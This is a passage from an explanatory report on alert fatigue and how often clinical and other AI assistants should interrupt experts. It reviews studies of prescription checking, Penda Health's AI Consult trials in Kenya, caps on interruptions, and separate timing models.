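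The complaints fit the idea that correct but minor alerts are a burden. Students who disliked the suggestions often said they were irrelevant, and none said they were incorrect. Students explicitly rejected only six suggestions, five of which proposed making code more efficient or better organised. The task rewarded code that passed its tests, so such advice could be correct and still not worth reading. It might be valuable to a programmer preparing the same code for long-term use.

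### Do language models give fewer irrelevant alerts than rules?

*A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between a hospital's rule-based system, which staff had maintained for over 20 years, and a language model that looked up drug information in a structured database. The study checked 100 inpatients' records for five kinds of prescribing problem each, making 500 checks in all. A senior pharmacist identified 37 real problems.

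The rules raised about 48 alerts and found 25 of the problems. The language model raised about 35 alerts and found 26, with only about nine false alerts, compared with about 23 for the rules. The pharmacist, working from memory, raised no false alerts but found only 17 of the problems.

The rules missed every problem involving special populations, such as older patients or those with poor kidney function. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to information that was in the notes but not in the fields the rules could read. The language model found most of these problems. Its weakest category was whether a drug suited the patient's diagnosis, where only 46% of its alerts were right. One reason was that it flagged saline used to dilute drugs and flush lines, which is routine in hospitals but not listed in the product leaflet.

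This result is encouraging, but the test may have favoured the language model. The pharmacist who decided which problems were real used the same drug database as the model, so both could have missed problems that the database leaves out. The test also covered only one hospital's rules, and it measured the alerts' accuracy but not how clinicians responded to them.

The result also depended on the database. On more than 1,000 artificial prescriptions, 79% of the full system's alerts were right, compared with 39% for a language model without the database. These prescriptions came from drug leaflets, which probably made them easier for the full system than real ones. Even so, replacing a set of rules with a language model and a prompt could easily increase the number of false alerts.

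Ong and colleagues' results support that concern. They tested language models on 40 written cases containing 91 prescribing errors and compared the best model with pharmacists. The table shows their results alongside Zhu and colleagues'. Precision is the same as positive predictive value.

| Study | Who or what checked | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Hospital's rules | 52% | 68% |
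| | Language model with drug database | 74% | 70% |
| | Pharmacist from memory | 100% | 46% |
| Ong and colleagues | Language model | 35% | 51% |
| | Pharmacist | 52% | 46% |
| | Pharmacist with language model | 57% | 61% |

In Ong and colleagues' study, about two thirds of the model's flags were wrong by this measure, though some may have correctly identified problems that the experts hadn't listed. The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is much weaker than current models. Pharmacists seemed to do better with the model than without it, but the overall difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. On dosing problems, their accuracy was lower with the model (43%) than without it (52%), possibly because it sometimes misled them. Ong and colleagues didn't include a rule-based system because such systems differ so much between hospitals.

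In Normand and colleagues' study, the model found some issue in all 206 patients who had one, and 94.5% of the patients it flagged had a real issue. But it got everything right, including what to do, for only 46.9% of patients. The 94.5% figure would also be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose many patients at risk, and about three quarters of the sample had an issue. The model wrongly flagged 16.9% of the patients without one. If only 10% of patients had an issue and the model's error rates stayed the same, about 40% of the patients it flagged would have a real one.

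The reviewing clinician also saw the model's output before deciding whether a patient had an issue, which probably made agreement more likely. The clinician's verdicts matched the model's original output in 95.7% of cases, but Normand and colleagues calculated that reruns of the model would match those verdicts in only about 88%.

Context-sensitive alerts don't always require a language model. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* describes MedGuard, a machine-learned system that flags prescriptions that don't seem to match the patient's diagnoses. It raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and clinicians accepted 56.55% of the alerts. That acceptance rate is higher than most rule-based systems achieve, but the study did not directly compare MedGuard with one. Clinicians could also accept an alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, without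 changing the drug.

### Language models as filters for older alerts

A hospital could also keep its existing alerts and use a language model to filter out the irrelevant ones. This avoids much of the problem of alerts that are true but minor, because the model can't add alerts of its own. Staff can also still switch off the original rules one at a time.

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a similar approach for sepsis. An existing model, COMPOSER, calculated each patient's risk. When the score fell near the alert threshold, a language model read the clinical notes and looked for signs of sepsis or of conditions that resemble it. This reduced false alarms, and the combined system performed about as well in live use as it had on past records.

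Using the language model only for borderline scores reduced computing costs. It also makes sense as a way to limit harm, because the language model couldn't suppress alerts about patients with very high risk scores. But these results concern detection, and clinicians won't necessarily respond better to the remaining alerts because there are fewer false alarms.

Drug-allergy alerts are another good candidate because some concern drugs that the patient has since taken safely, as in the intensive care study mentioned earlier. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) uses records of earlier doses to identify drugs that a patient tolerates. It does not use a language model, and it reports that language-model studies had not yet used individual patients' data to decide which alerts to suppress. A language model might add information from the patient's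 notes, such as a description of the original reaction or of a later dose that caused no trouble.

A filter needs the same kind of threshold as an assistant that decides whether to speak. In the earlier example that allowed for alert fatigue, the filter should drop an alert only if the chance of a real problem is below 18.75%. The threshold would usually be lower for a more dangerous problem. A language model that dropped every alert it thought more likely wrong than right would therefore drop too many.

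Physicians are unlikely to notice when a filter wrongly removes an alert. Hospitals could therefore exempt the most dangerous drug combinations from filtering and have a pharmacist regularly review a sample of the removed alerts.

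## A language model that interrupts clinicians in Nairobi

Most of the language-model assistants described so far worked on past records or simulated cases. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has used one in patient care since February 2024. The assistant, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during a visit and comments on them. Two large studies have compared clinicians who had it with colleagues who didn't.

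Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who in Kenya diagnose and prescribe independently without being doctors. They study for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda first tried rule-based reminders. With these and other efforts to improve care, adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year. But the rules covered only some common conditions, and clinical officers see a wide range of patients, from feverish babies to adults with chest pain.

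### From a button to a background check

In the first version of AI Consult, the clinician clicked a button and chose a type of feedback, and GPT-4o commented on the notes. These comments weren't interruptions, because the clinician had asked for them.

Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use of the assistant rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. Korom and colleagues put it at about 60%, presumably at a later date. Clinicians chose a one-paragraph summary in 61% of requests and the longer, more educational review in 15%. In interviews, some said they consulted the assistant only for complex or unclear cases. Obong'o and colleagues conclude that clinicians who are too confident won't ask for help they need, and recommend looking for alternatives to a button.

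Clinicians gave a thumbs up to 99.5% of the responses they rated, but they often did not act on the advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan doctors examined 1,469 visits in which clinicians had requested the longer review. In 62% of these visits, the clinician changed nothing in response. In 3.4%, the model had invented or misread something, such as reading "FGC" (fair general condition) as "female genital circumcision".

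The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and clinicians adopted at least part of it in 67 of those (58%). Of the original notes, 547 contained a safety problem, and the assistant's advice led clinicians to fix or reduce it in only 118 (22%). The 58% probably overstates how often the advice led clinicians to make a mistake, so comparing the two rates may make clinicians look more receptive to bad advice than they were. When Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the most serious cases, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down, and a clinician adopts that kind of advice by changing nothing.

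In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a version of the tool that runs in the background. It checks the notes at several points in every visit, from the first complaint to the treatment plan, and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell, which they can open or ignore |
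| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up, which they must read and acknowledge |

The red pop-up is interruptive but isn't a hard stop, because the clinician can acknowledge it and carry on unchanged.

The optional alerts can also help clinicians find serious conditions. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a visit in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and suggested checking his heart. Njeri heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri would not have clicked a button to ask for advice about an apparent cold.

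### Fixing the alerts

Penda first considered checking the notes only when the patient left the room for the laboratory or pharmacy. This is a natural breakpoint, but by then the clinician had often told the patient what would happen next and found it uncomfortable to take back. Penda settled on running a check whenever the clinician finished typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis, and moved to another. This was still too late for clinicians who wrote their notes after the visit, when the patient might already have collected the medication, so Penda coached them to write as they went. For some, this was a major change in how they worked.

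The new trigger could set off a loop of alerts. A clinician might be halfway through the clinical notes when a red alert appeared about an earlier step. Acknowledging the alert counted as a trigger, so the software checked the unfinished notes and could raise another red alert about them. Penda's testers found this loop before launch, and engineers changed the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer triggered a check.

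Penda controlled how easily an alert turned red mainly through the model's prompt, which defined each colour and gave examples. Early versions raised red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, and for gaps in the patient's history. Penda kept missing vital signs red because so much else depends on them. Asking for the missing history was reasonable, but filling every gap would have required far more detailed notes than the clinics were used to, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. The history alerts were correct but minor, so a more accurate model would still have raised them.

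Other alerts were wrong for the setting. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes an alert about a missing blood pressure reading for a child, which Penda doesn't routinely take. Some problems remained after the revisions. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting everything.

The first design had only red pop-ups. Testing showed that many opportunities to improve care were worth mentioning but didn't justify an interruption, so Penda added the yellow bell. It added the green tick because clinicians who saw no alert would wait in case one was still coming. A silent assistant can therefore still take up an expert's time if the expert can't tell whether it has finished.

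Replies slowed down after launch, when many clinicians were using the assistant at once, and some arrived too late to be useful. Penda discovered this by watching clinicians work at every clinic, then rewrote the software so that replies took less than three seconds on average. It had chosen GPT-4o partly for speed, judging that a slower model with better reasoning would help less if its advice came after the clinician's decision.

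### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the background version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran in shadow mode, which logged the alerts without showing them. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the two groups in their paper add up to 39,579. The main comparison starts on 1 March, after a month in which clinicians got used to the assistant and Penda fixed problems.

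A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the assistant. Diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the assistant (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%), and treatment errors were 13% less common (7% to 18%). Clinicians with the assistant made one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the assistant and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

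The physicians who rated the visits often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one, so it doesn't explain the result. But it makes the error rates hard to interpret, since a different physician might have found no error in many of the same visits.

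A bigger concern is that the raters saw only the notes. The assistant prompts clinicians to add missing details, so a clinician could get a better rating by writing more down, even if they examined the patient in the same way. By the end of the study, a typical note was 600 characters long with the assistant and 490 without it. The largest fall, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where documentation matters most. But the raters also found fewer wrong diagnoses and wrong drugs, which makes it less likely that better notes explain the whole improvement.

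OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, took part in the analysis and chose the physician raters. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. Hiding the groups from the raters limited how much these interests could have influenced the result, but a result this favourable to both companies needed independent confirmation.

Visits also took longer with the assistant, lasting a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Clinicians therefore spent about 48 extra minutes for each treatment error avoided. This is a rough estimate because it comes from medians and because the same minutes also prevented other errors. Whether the time was well spent depends on how serious the errors were. Preventing a dangerous drug interaction would easily be worth 48 minutes, but adding a missing piece of advice to the patient might not be.

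### Visits left in red

Penda's main measure of whether clinicians acted on alerts was the share of visits "left in red", meaning the last check in at least one category was still red. If the clinician fixed the problem, the next check would usually turn yellow or green. Shadow mode allowed the same calculation for clinicians who never saw the alerts.

In the first month, clinicians with the assistant did little better than those without it. Both groups initially left 35% to 40% of visits in red. Requiring clinicians to click on an alert did not ensure that they acted on it or even read it.

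Penda then campaigned to change this. Respected colleagues explained the assistant and coached other clinicians each week, and managers praised those who used it well. Penda also showed each clinician their rate and how it ranked among their peers, which surprised many of them. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% for clinicians with the assistant and stayed at about 40% for those in shadow mode.

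Coaching probably explains much of the improvement, but Penda also made the alerts faster and more reliable at around the same time, and the two effects can't be separated in this study. The evidence that the campaign reduced errors is weaker. The assistant cut treatment errors by 4% in the first month and by 13% afterwards, but the confidence intervals overlap (−3% to 11% and 7% to 18%), so the difference could be due to chance.

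Ranking clinicians on this measure also carries a risk, because a clinician can clear a red alert by changing the treatment or by changing what the note says about it, and the software can't always tell which happened. Zero isn't necessarily the right target either, since some red alerts are wrong. The clinicians who left the fewest visits in red (the 10th percentile) went from 20% to none. Among those who left the most (the 90th percentile), the rate rose again towards the end of the campaign, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had disengaged.

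Clinicians also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which the first check in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% with the assistant, while in shadow mode it stayed between 45% and 50%. At four patients an hour, that means about 1.4 visits an hour with a red pop-up instead of 1.8. Clinicians seem to have learned from earlier alerts, although they may partly have learned to write notes that don't trigger red alerts. The study did not test whether the improvement would last without the assistant.

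This is a good way to reduce the number of alerts, because clinicians are also making fewer errors. But as clinicians improve, a smaller share of the remaining alerts may be correct, as with Meyer and Bitan's better operators. A threshold that suited the first month may therefore be too loose a year later.

Two deaths during the study show how much can depend on whether a clinician sees an alert. The first patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician was in the shadow-mode group. The software logged several red alerts recommending closer examination, but nobody saw them. The second was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician had the assistant. Several red alerts recommended oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing, but this was early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear, and it is unclear whether the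 clinician saw them. Penda's reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable.

Shadow mode gives researchers a clean comparison, but nobody acts on the warnings it records. A hospital could have a senior clinician review the most serious hidden alerts as they arise. This would make the comparison slightly less clean, but that seems worth accepting for a chance to prevent a death.

### What a green tick did not guarantee

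Korom and colleagues also compared the physicians' ratings with the colour of the last check. The figures cover both groups, so they include colours that clinicians in shadow mode never saw.

| Colour of the last check | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors | Errors in tests ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

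The colours were informative for diagnosis and treatment, which supports using visits left in red as a measure. They gave the clinician almost no information for the choice of tests.

Even when the last check was green, the raters found a diagnostic error in about one visit in five and a treatment error in one in three. Some of these errors reflect strict or inconsistent rating, but others were real. In one case, the assistant failed to suggest a safer alternative to a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. In another, a positive test for a stomach infection went unaddressed.

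The tick shows clinicians that they can stop waiting, but it also looks like approval. This may worsen overreliance, because people are especially prone to trust a machine when it reports that all is well. A grey mark meaning "check finished" might stop the waiting without suggesting that the plan is correct.

Nobody knows whether the tick made Penda's clinicians less careful, but researchers could use shadow mode to find out. They could take visits in which every first check was green and compare those where the clinician saw the ticks with those where the software hid them. If clinicians made more errors when they saw the ticks, over-trust would be a likely reason.

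### A trial that followed patients

The 2025 study couldn't show whether patients recovered better with the assistant. In follow-up calls, which only about 40% of patients answered, 3.8% of those treated with the assistant said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that measured patients' outcomes. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the assistant but had no role in the trial. Two of the authors, including Korom, hold stock options in Penda.

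The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the assistant and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. All of a clinician's patients were in the same group, which makes this a cluster-randomised trial. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

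Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are compatible with anything from a large benefit to a slight harm.

The raw and adjusted figures can show opposite effects if the two groups' patients came from different clinics. An invented example with two clinics shows how.

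| | Failures with the assistant | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The assistant does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients went to the clinic where failure is more common.

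In the real trial, the clinics were also split very unevenly between the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients treated with the assistant and 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. With only 103 clinicians, such imbalances can arise by chance, so the adjusted figure is the better estimate. But it is based on 196 failures, or about 12 per clinic, which is little data for estimating how the clinics differ.

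The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the assistant. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. If that average favours the assistant, most of the clinics' estimates will too.

### Good advice that clinicians did not follow

A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%.

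Making alerts accurate evidently isn't enough to make experts act on them. The panel in Nairobi judged that 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow an alert were unjustified, whereas physicians in Seoul overrode most alerts and were usually right to, because few of the alerts were appropriate.

One explanation is that an appropriate alert isn't always worth acting on. Njeri told NPR that the recommendations were helpful about half the time and that the rest were seldom wrong. Clinicians may also know things the notes leave out, such as that a patient can't afford a test or has refused an injection. If so, a panel that reads only the notes will sometimes blame the clinician unfairly. But that is unlikely to explain most of the 72%. The earlier campaign suggests that clinicians can act on many more alerts when colleagues encourage them to.

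The trial introduced no extra incentives to use the assistant. It is therefore a fair test of what happens when a clinic installs an assistant and lets clinicians decide how to use it, but it is less informative about how much the advice could achieve if clinicians acted on it.

### Why better notes did not clearly mean healthier patients

The panel rated the notes from 2,000 visits in the trial and found those written with the assistant better. The odds of a higher rating were about 70% greater for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. The most obvious reason patients didn't clearly benefit is that most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway. Trial co-author Alastair Denniston says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even meaningful improvements in reasoning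 may change outcomes only slightly.

The 2025 figures suggest that the effect on treatment failure could be small. Suppose a treatment error doubles a patient's risk of treatment failure and the assistant reduces the share of visits with such an error from 57% to 49%. If 2.0% of treatments fail without the assistant, about 1.9% will fail with it, which is one fewer per 1,000 patients. The trial was large enough to reliably detect a much larger fall, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, another of its authors, told NPR that about 139,000 patients would be needed to detect a meaningful difference.

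The same arithmetic makes a modest benefit more plausible than one as large as 23%. Even if every failure resulted from a treatment error, a 13% fall in those errors would reduce failures by only 13%. The assistant could reduce failures by more if it mainly prevented the most dangerous errors. There is some sign that it helped more when the stakes were higher, as treatment errors in the 2025 study fell by 18% in visits with a red alert about treatment.

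A modest benefit could be worth having. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The language model cost 4 cents per patient, so preventing one failure would cost about $8 if the central estimate is right, excluding staff time and the cost of building and running the system. The median visit in this trial lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time seen in the earlier study largely disappeared.

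Some of the improvement may also have been in the notes rather than the care. When the researchers counted specific actions, they found little difference. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, 42% received proper treatment with the assistant and 46% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. New diagnoses of high blood pressure and of malnutrition in children were about as common in both groups. The numbers were small (315 patients for fever, 250 for malnutrition, and 285 new diagnoses of high blood pressure), so all three comparisons could have missed modest improvements, but a large improvement in decisions should have shown up in some of them.

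The control group may also have performed better than clinicians with no exposure to AI Consult, which would make the assistant look less useful than it was. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in mostly the same clinics, so some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult already and may have kept what they had learned. Clinicians in the two groups also worked alongside each other and could pass on advice.

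Finally, the outcomes measured may not capture all the benefits of good care. Fourteen days is too short to see most of the benefit of treating high blood pressure, and finding a heart defect may prevent harm that would otherwise appear months later. Bad care can even look better than good care when judged by patients' reports. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate drug looked for care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that some patients were satisfied because they got the medication they wanted.

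### Whether specialists would benefit

Clinical officers are skilled, but they have shorter training than specialists, treat almost every kind of illness and often have no specialist to ask. These differences affect how often an assistant should interrupt them. The physicians found treatment errors in about half of the officers' visits, so even a treatment alert given at random would have had a good chance of being right.

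A specialist's errors would be much rarer. In the 2025 study, treatment errors occurred in about 53% of visits overall and 68% of those left in red, so the odds of an error were roughly twice as high in red visits as overall. If the same were true for a specialist who makes a treatment error in 2% of visits, fewer than 4% of the visits marked red would contain one. The raters' disagreements probably make the assistant look worse at identifying visits with errors than it was, and a newer model would do better. Even so, Penda's thresholds would almost certainly produce too many red alerts for a specialist.

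Specialists might also be harder to persuade. At Penda, some clinicians didn't consult the assistant when they felt confident, and specialists have more reason for confidence. An assistant that checked their work in the background would alert them without being asked, but they could still dismiss its alerts, as many clinical officers did.

However, Penda already audits its clinicians' work and gives them regular feedback, which leaves less for an assistant to improve than at a clinic without such support. A specialist working outside their own field, such as a surgeon managing a patient's diabetes, may also err as often as a generalist. Richard Riley, another of the trial's authors, says researchers still need to test whether the findings apply in richer countries, where standards of care are already high.

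## Setting and learning how often to speak

A specialist using Penda's assistant would probably get too many red alerts, so a hospital would need ways to reduce them. The hospital can set limits by hand, or the software can learn from which interruptions experts accept. Acceptance is easy to record, but training on it can make an assistant suppress its most important warnings.

### Five controls

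| Control | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Drops warnings that are too unlikely to be right | Lets through any number of correct but minor remarks |
| Cap | Limits interjections per hour or per case | May run out before something serious happens |
| Repeat suppression | Shows the same warning only once | The patient's condition may have changed since |
| Separate timing model | Decides whether to speak before the main model writes anything | May know little about the problem itself |
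| Expert's own settings | Let each expert choose how much to hear | Experts can turn off warnings they need |

The controls work best together, and their order matters. Suppose an assistant may interrupt a physician three times an hour. If it shows remarks as it generates them, it may use all three on an old kidney test, an unexplained prescription and a cheaper brand, and then be unable to mention the metoclopramide. The assistant should therefore remove unlikely warnings and repeats before counting anything towards the cap. Because the assistant can't rank remarks it hasn't generated yet, the hospital should also exempt warnings about dangerous problems from the cap.

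*A Clinical Decision Support System for Post-Surgical Cardiovascular Remote Monitoring* (Pylarinou, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that combines most of these controls for patients recovering from heart surgery. The software would raise an active alert only when the estimated chance of a complication passed a cut-off the hospital unit had set, and would show lesser findings only on a dashboard. Each unit would have a limit on alerts, clinicians could silence repeats of the same finding for a set time, and a log would record what the software held back. No hospital uses the system yet, so it is unclear how well the combination works.

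There is little evidence for any particular cap. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) cites a study of nurses in UK hospitals. Those who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than 10. But nurses with more alerts may have had sicker patients and less time, so the study doesn't show that either number is a good limit.

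The case for suppressing repeats is stronger. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* examined 101,492 drug-allergy alerts at an Alabama hospital in 2023, an average of 11 per patient. In 70% of alerts, the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% they had received it after staff recorded the allergy. The study suggests that hospitals could suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts. The lower figure is safer, because a dose given before the allergy was recorded may have caused the reaction. Even a later dose doesn't prove that the patient tolerated the drug.

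Experts' own settings are useful for matters of taste, such as whether a remark appears as a note or a pop-up. Letting experts choose which problems they hear about is riskier, since the clinicians most confident in their judgement may turn off the most warnings. A hospital could let experts adjust minor remarks but keep control of warnings about dangerous problems.

### Interruption budgets

*Ask Less, Ask Better*, an October 2026 study, tested caps on the questions that eight language models could ask users while acting as agents in customer service and online shopping. It did not test warnings to experts. The users were simulated and revealed their preferences only when asked.

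Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session, so the researchers tested budgets of one, two and three. Each agent's prompt stated its budget. A language model checked each message, and any that asked the user for optional input counted as one question. Requests that the company's rules required, such as proof of identity, were exempt. Once an agent had used up its budget, the software blocked further questions and the agent had to continue without the answers.

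The researchers also scored the burden of each question. Every question started at 1 point, with up to 1 more added if it was hard to read and up to 1 more if it wasn't worth asking. Another language model rated readability out of 20 and value out of 10, without seeing the user's reply. A question rated 15 for readability and 4 for value would score 1 + 0.25 + 0.6 = 1.85. Asking a customer to confirm the only order they have placed gets a low value rating, while asking whether they would accept a replacement gets a high one.

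To check this measure, two people compared pairs of transcripts. When both conversations contained the same number of questions, they judged the one that scored higher on the measure more tiring 75% of the time, excluding ties. The rating for value alone predicted their judgments almost as well (74%), but the number of words in the questions predicted them barely better than guessing (57%). This suggests that unnecessary questions are more tiring than long ones, although the two people only read the conversations.

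| Budget | Cut in attention cost | Share of task score kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The third column makes budgets look better than they are, because agents that asked nothing already earned much of the score. Limiting agents to one question lost about half of the gain from asking. But questions beyond the third gained only 1.8 points per unit of cost, compared with an average of 3.5 for all questions. A designer could cap warnings in the same way, at the point where one more is no longer worth the attention it takes.

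Telling the agents to ask sparingly cut the cost by only 16%. In INT-Bench, GPT-5.2 also kept interrupting even when told to interrupt only if truly necessary, so a limit in software seems more reliable than a request in the prompt.

The best budget depended on the model. In the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When the researchers valued a unit of attention at three points, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one. A hospital that upgrades its assistant may therefore need to reset the budget, and a better model may warrant a higher one.

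A budget doesn't determine which questions the agent asks. In another version, the agent checked each question against a record of everything the user had already said. This cut the cost by a further 13% and lowered the score only slightly. The agent removed 20% of the questions with the lowest value ratings but only 5% of those with the highest. When it reviewed questions without the record, it removed good and bad ones at similar rates. An assistant for physicians could likewise check whether the chart or the physician has already addressed its concern.

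But the review sometimes blocked questions the agent needed to ask. In the shopping tasks, it mistook options listed on a product page for the shopper's preferences. Even agents with no budget learned only 31% of what these shoppers wanted, so the larger problem there was too few useful questions.

These results support using caps to control frequency, but the right number for warnings could be quite different because an assistant that can't give a warning may leave an expert's mistake in place, whereas an agent that can't ask a question has to guess. Simulated users also don't get tired, so the study can't show whether a cap prevents alert fatigue.

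### Separate models for timing

An assistant that uses a large language model to decide whether to speak has to run that model even when the decision is to stay silent. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model to make this decision. It represents a person's computer activity as a network that links each event, such as an edit or a web search, to the files, programs and pages involved. It then decides whether to run the language model and which items to pass to it.

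On a server, the small model took 11 milliseconds per event. Two language models trained to answer yes or no took 40 and 79 milliseconds, and one that wrote a suggestion before deciding took 3.9 seconds. On a laptop, the small model took 14 milliseconds and the language models took 0.16 to 12 seconds.

It was also somewhat more accurate, scoring 0.74 (0.5 is guessing) at picking out the events that called for help, compared with 0.67 for the best of the three language models. It scored only 0.64 at picking out the events where any suggestion would be unwelcome. These made up about 14% of the test, but an expert doing routine work would need silence far more often. The three language models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

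Adding the small model improved the suggestions of all 14 language models tested with it, raising F1 by an average of 16.7 points. F1 combines the share of suggestions that are right with the share of opportunities caught. Choosing the right context seems to have mattered more than better timing. When the language model ran at every event but still received the selected items, F1 was only 3.2 points lower. GPT-5.4 gained just 3.1 points overall, so the strongest models may benefit less.

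In *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared a separate timing model with larger models that decided for themselves when to speak. Their system, ProAgent, watches video for situations such as a pot about to boil over. A 4-billion-parameter model repeatedly chooses whether to stay silent or respond, and a second model writes the response. The table shows results when the systems were told in advance what to help with.

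| Who decided when to speak | F1 | Responses at the wrong time, per minute | Delay before first words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 36.2% | 2.05 | 14.6 s |
| GPT-6 | 32.4% | 2.49 | 16.6 s |
| Gemini | 31.6% | 2.29 | 14.6 s |
| Separate model, before training | 30.5% | 0.70 | 1.1 s |
| Separate model, after training | 42.4% | 0.04 | 1.1 s |

GPT-6 spoke at the wrong time about 150 times an hour, while the trained timing model did so about twice an hour. Using a separate model didn't improve F1 without training, and the untrained version scored lowest of the five systems. The improvement came from training on about 224,000 sequences that marked when to respond and when to stay silent. The trained model's F1 fell to 33.5% when the systems had only a general role instead of a specific objective.

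The large models' delays include network transfer and any extended reasoning, as well as the time spent deciding when to speak. Delays that long would still be a serious drawback on an emergency call. GPT-6 gave slightly more complete answers than ProAgent in this test, which supports using a fast model to decide when to speak and a stronger one to write the answers.

Neither study involved experts at work, where a timing model could fail badly. It might detect that a physician has paused, but it can't detect that the metoclopramide order is dangerous unless something has read the clinic letter. If the timing model decides whether to run the main model, the letter may go unread. A safer arrangement is for the main model to check every order and estimate the chance and seriousness of a problem, while the timing model estimates how disruptive an interruption would be now. The earlier rule for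 when to speak can then use both estimates.

### Training an assistant to suggest less

Developers have gone furthest in learning from which suggestions users accept in the field of code completion. A 2023 filter by Mozannar and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how the approach began. It predicted whether the user would accept a suggestion, and sometimes made its decision before the language model had produced one. After 30 rejections in a row, for example, there was little point in producing another suggestion. GitHub later built a minimal version of the filter into Copilot.

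The filter lacked important information about what programmers were doing. In a smaller set of 1,096 suggestions, Mozannar and colleagues predicted with 62% accuracy whether programmers would accept each one, using only the software's records. Accuracy rose to 84% when they added the programmers' own descriptions of their activity, such as thinking or checking documentation.

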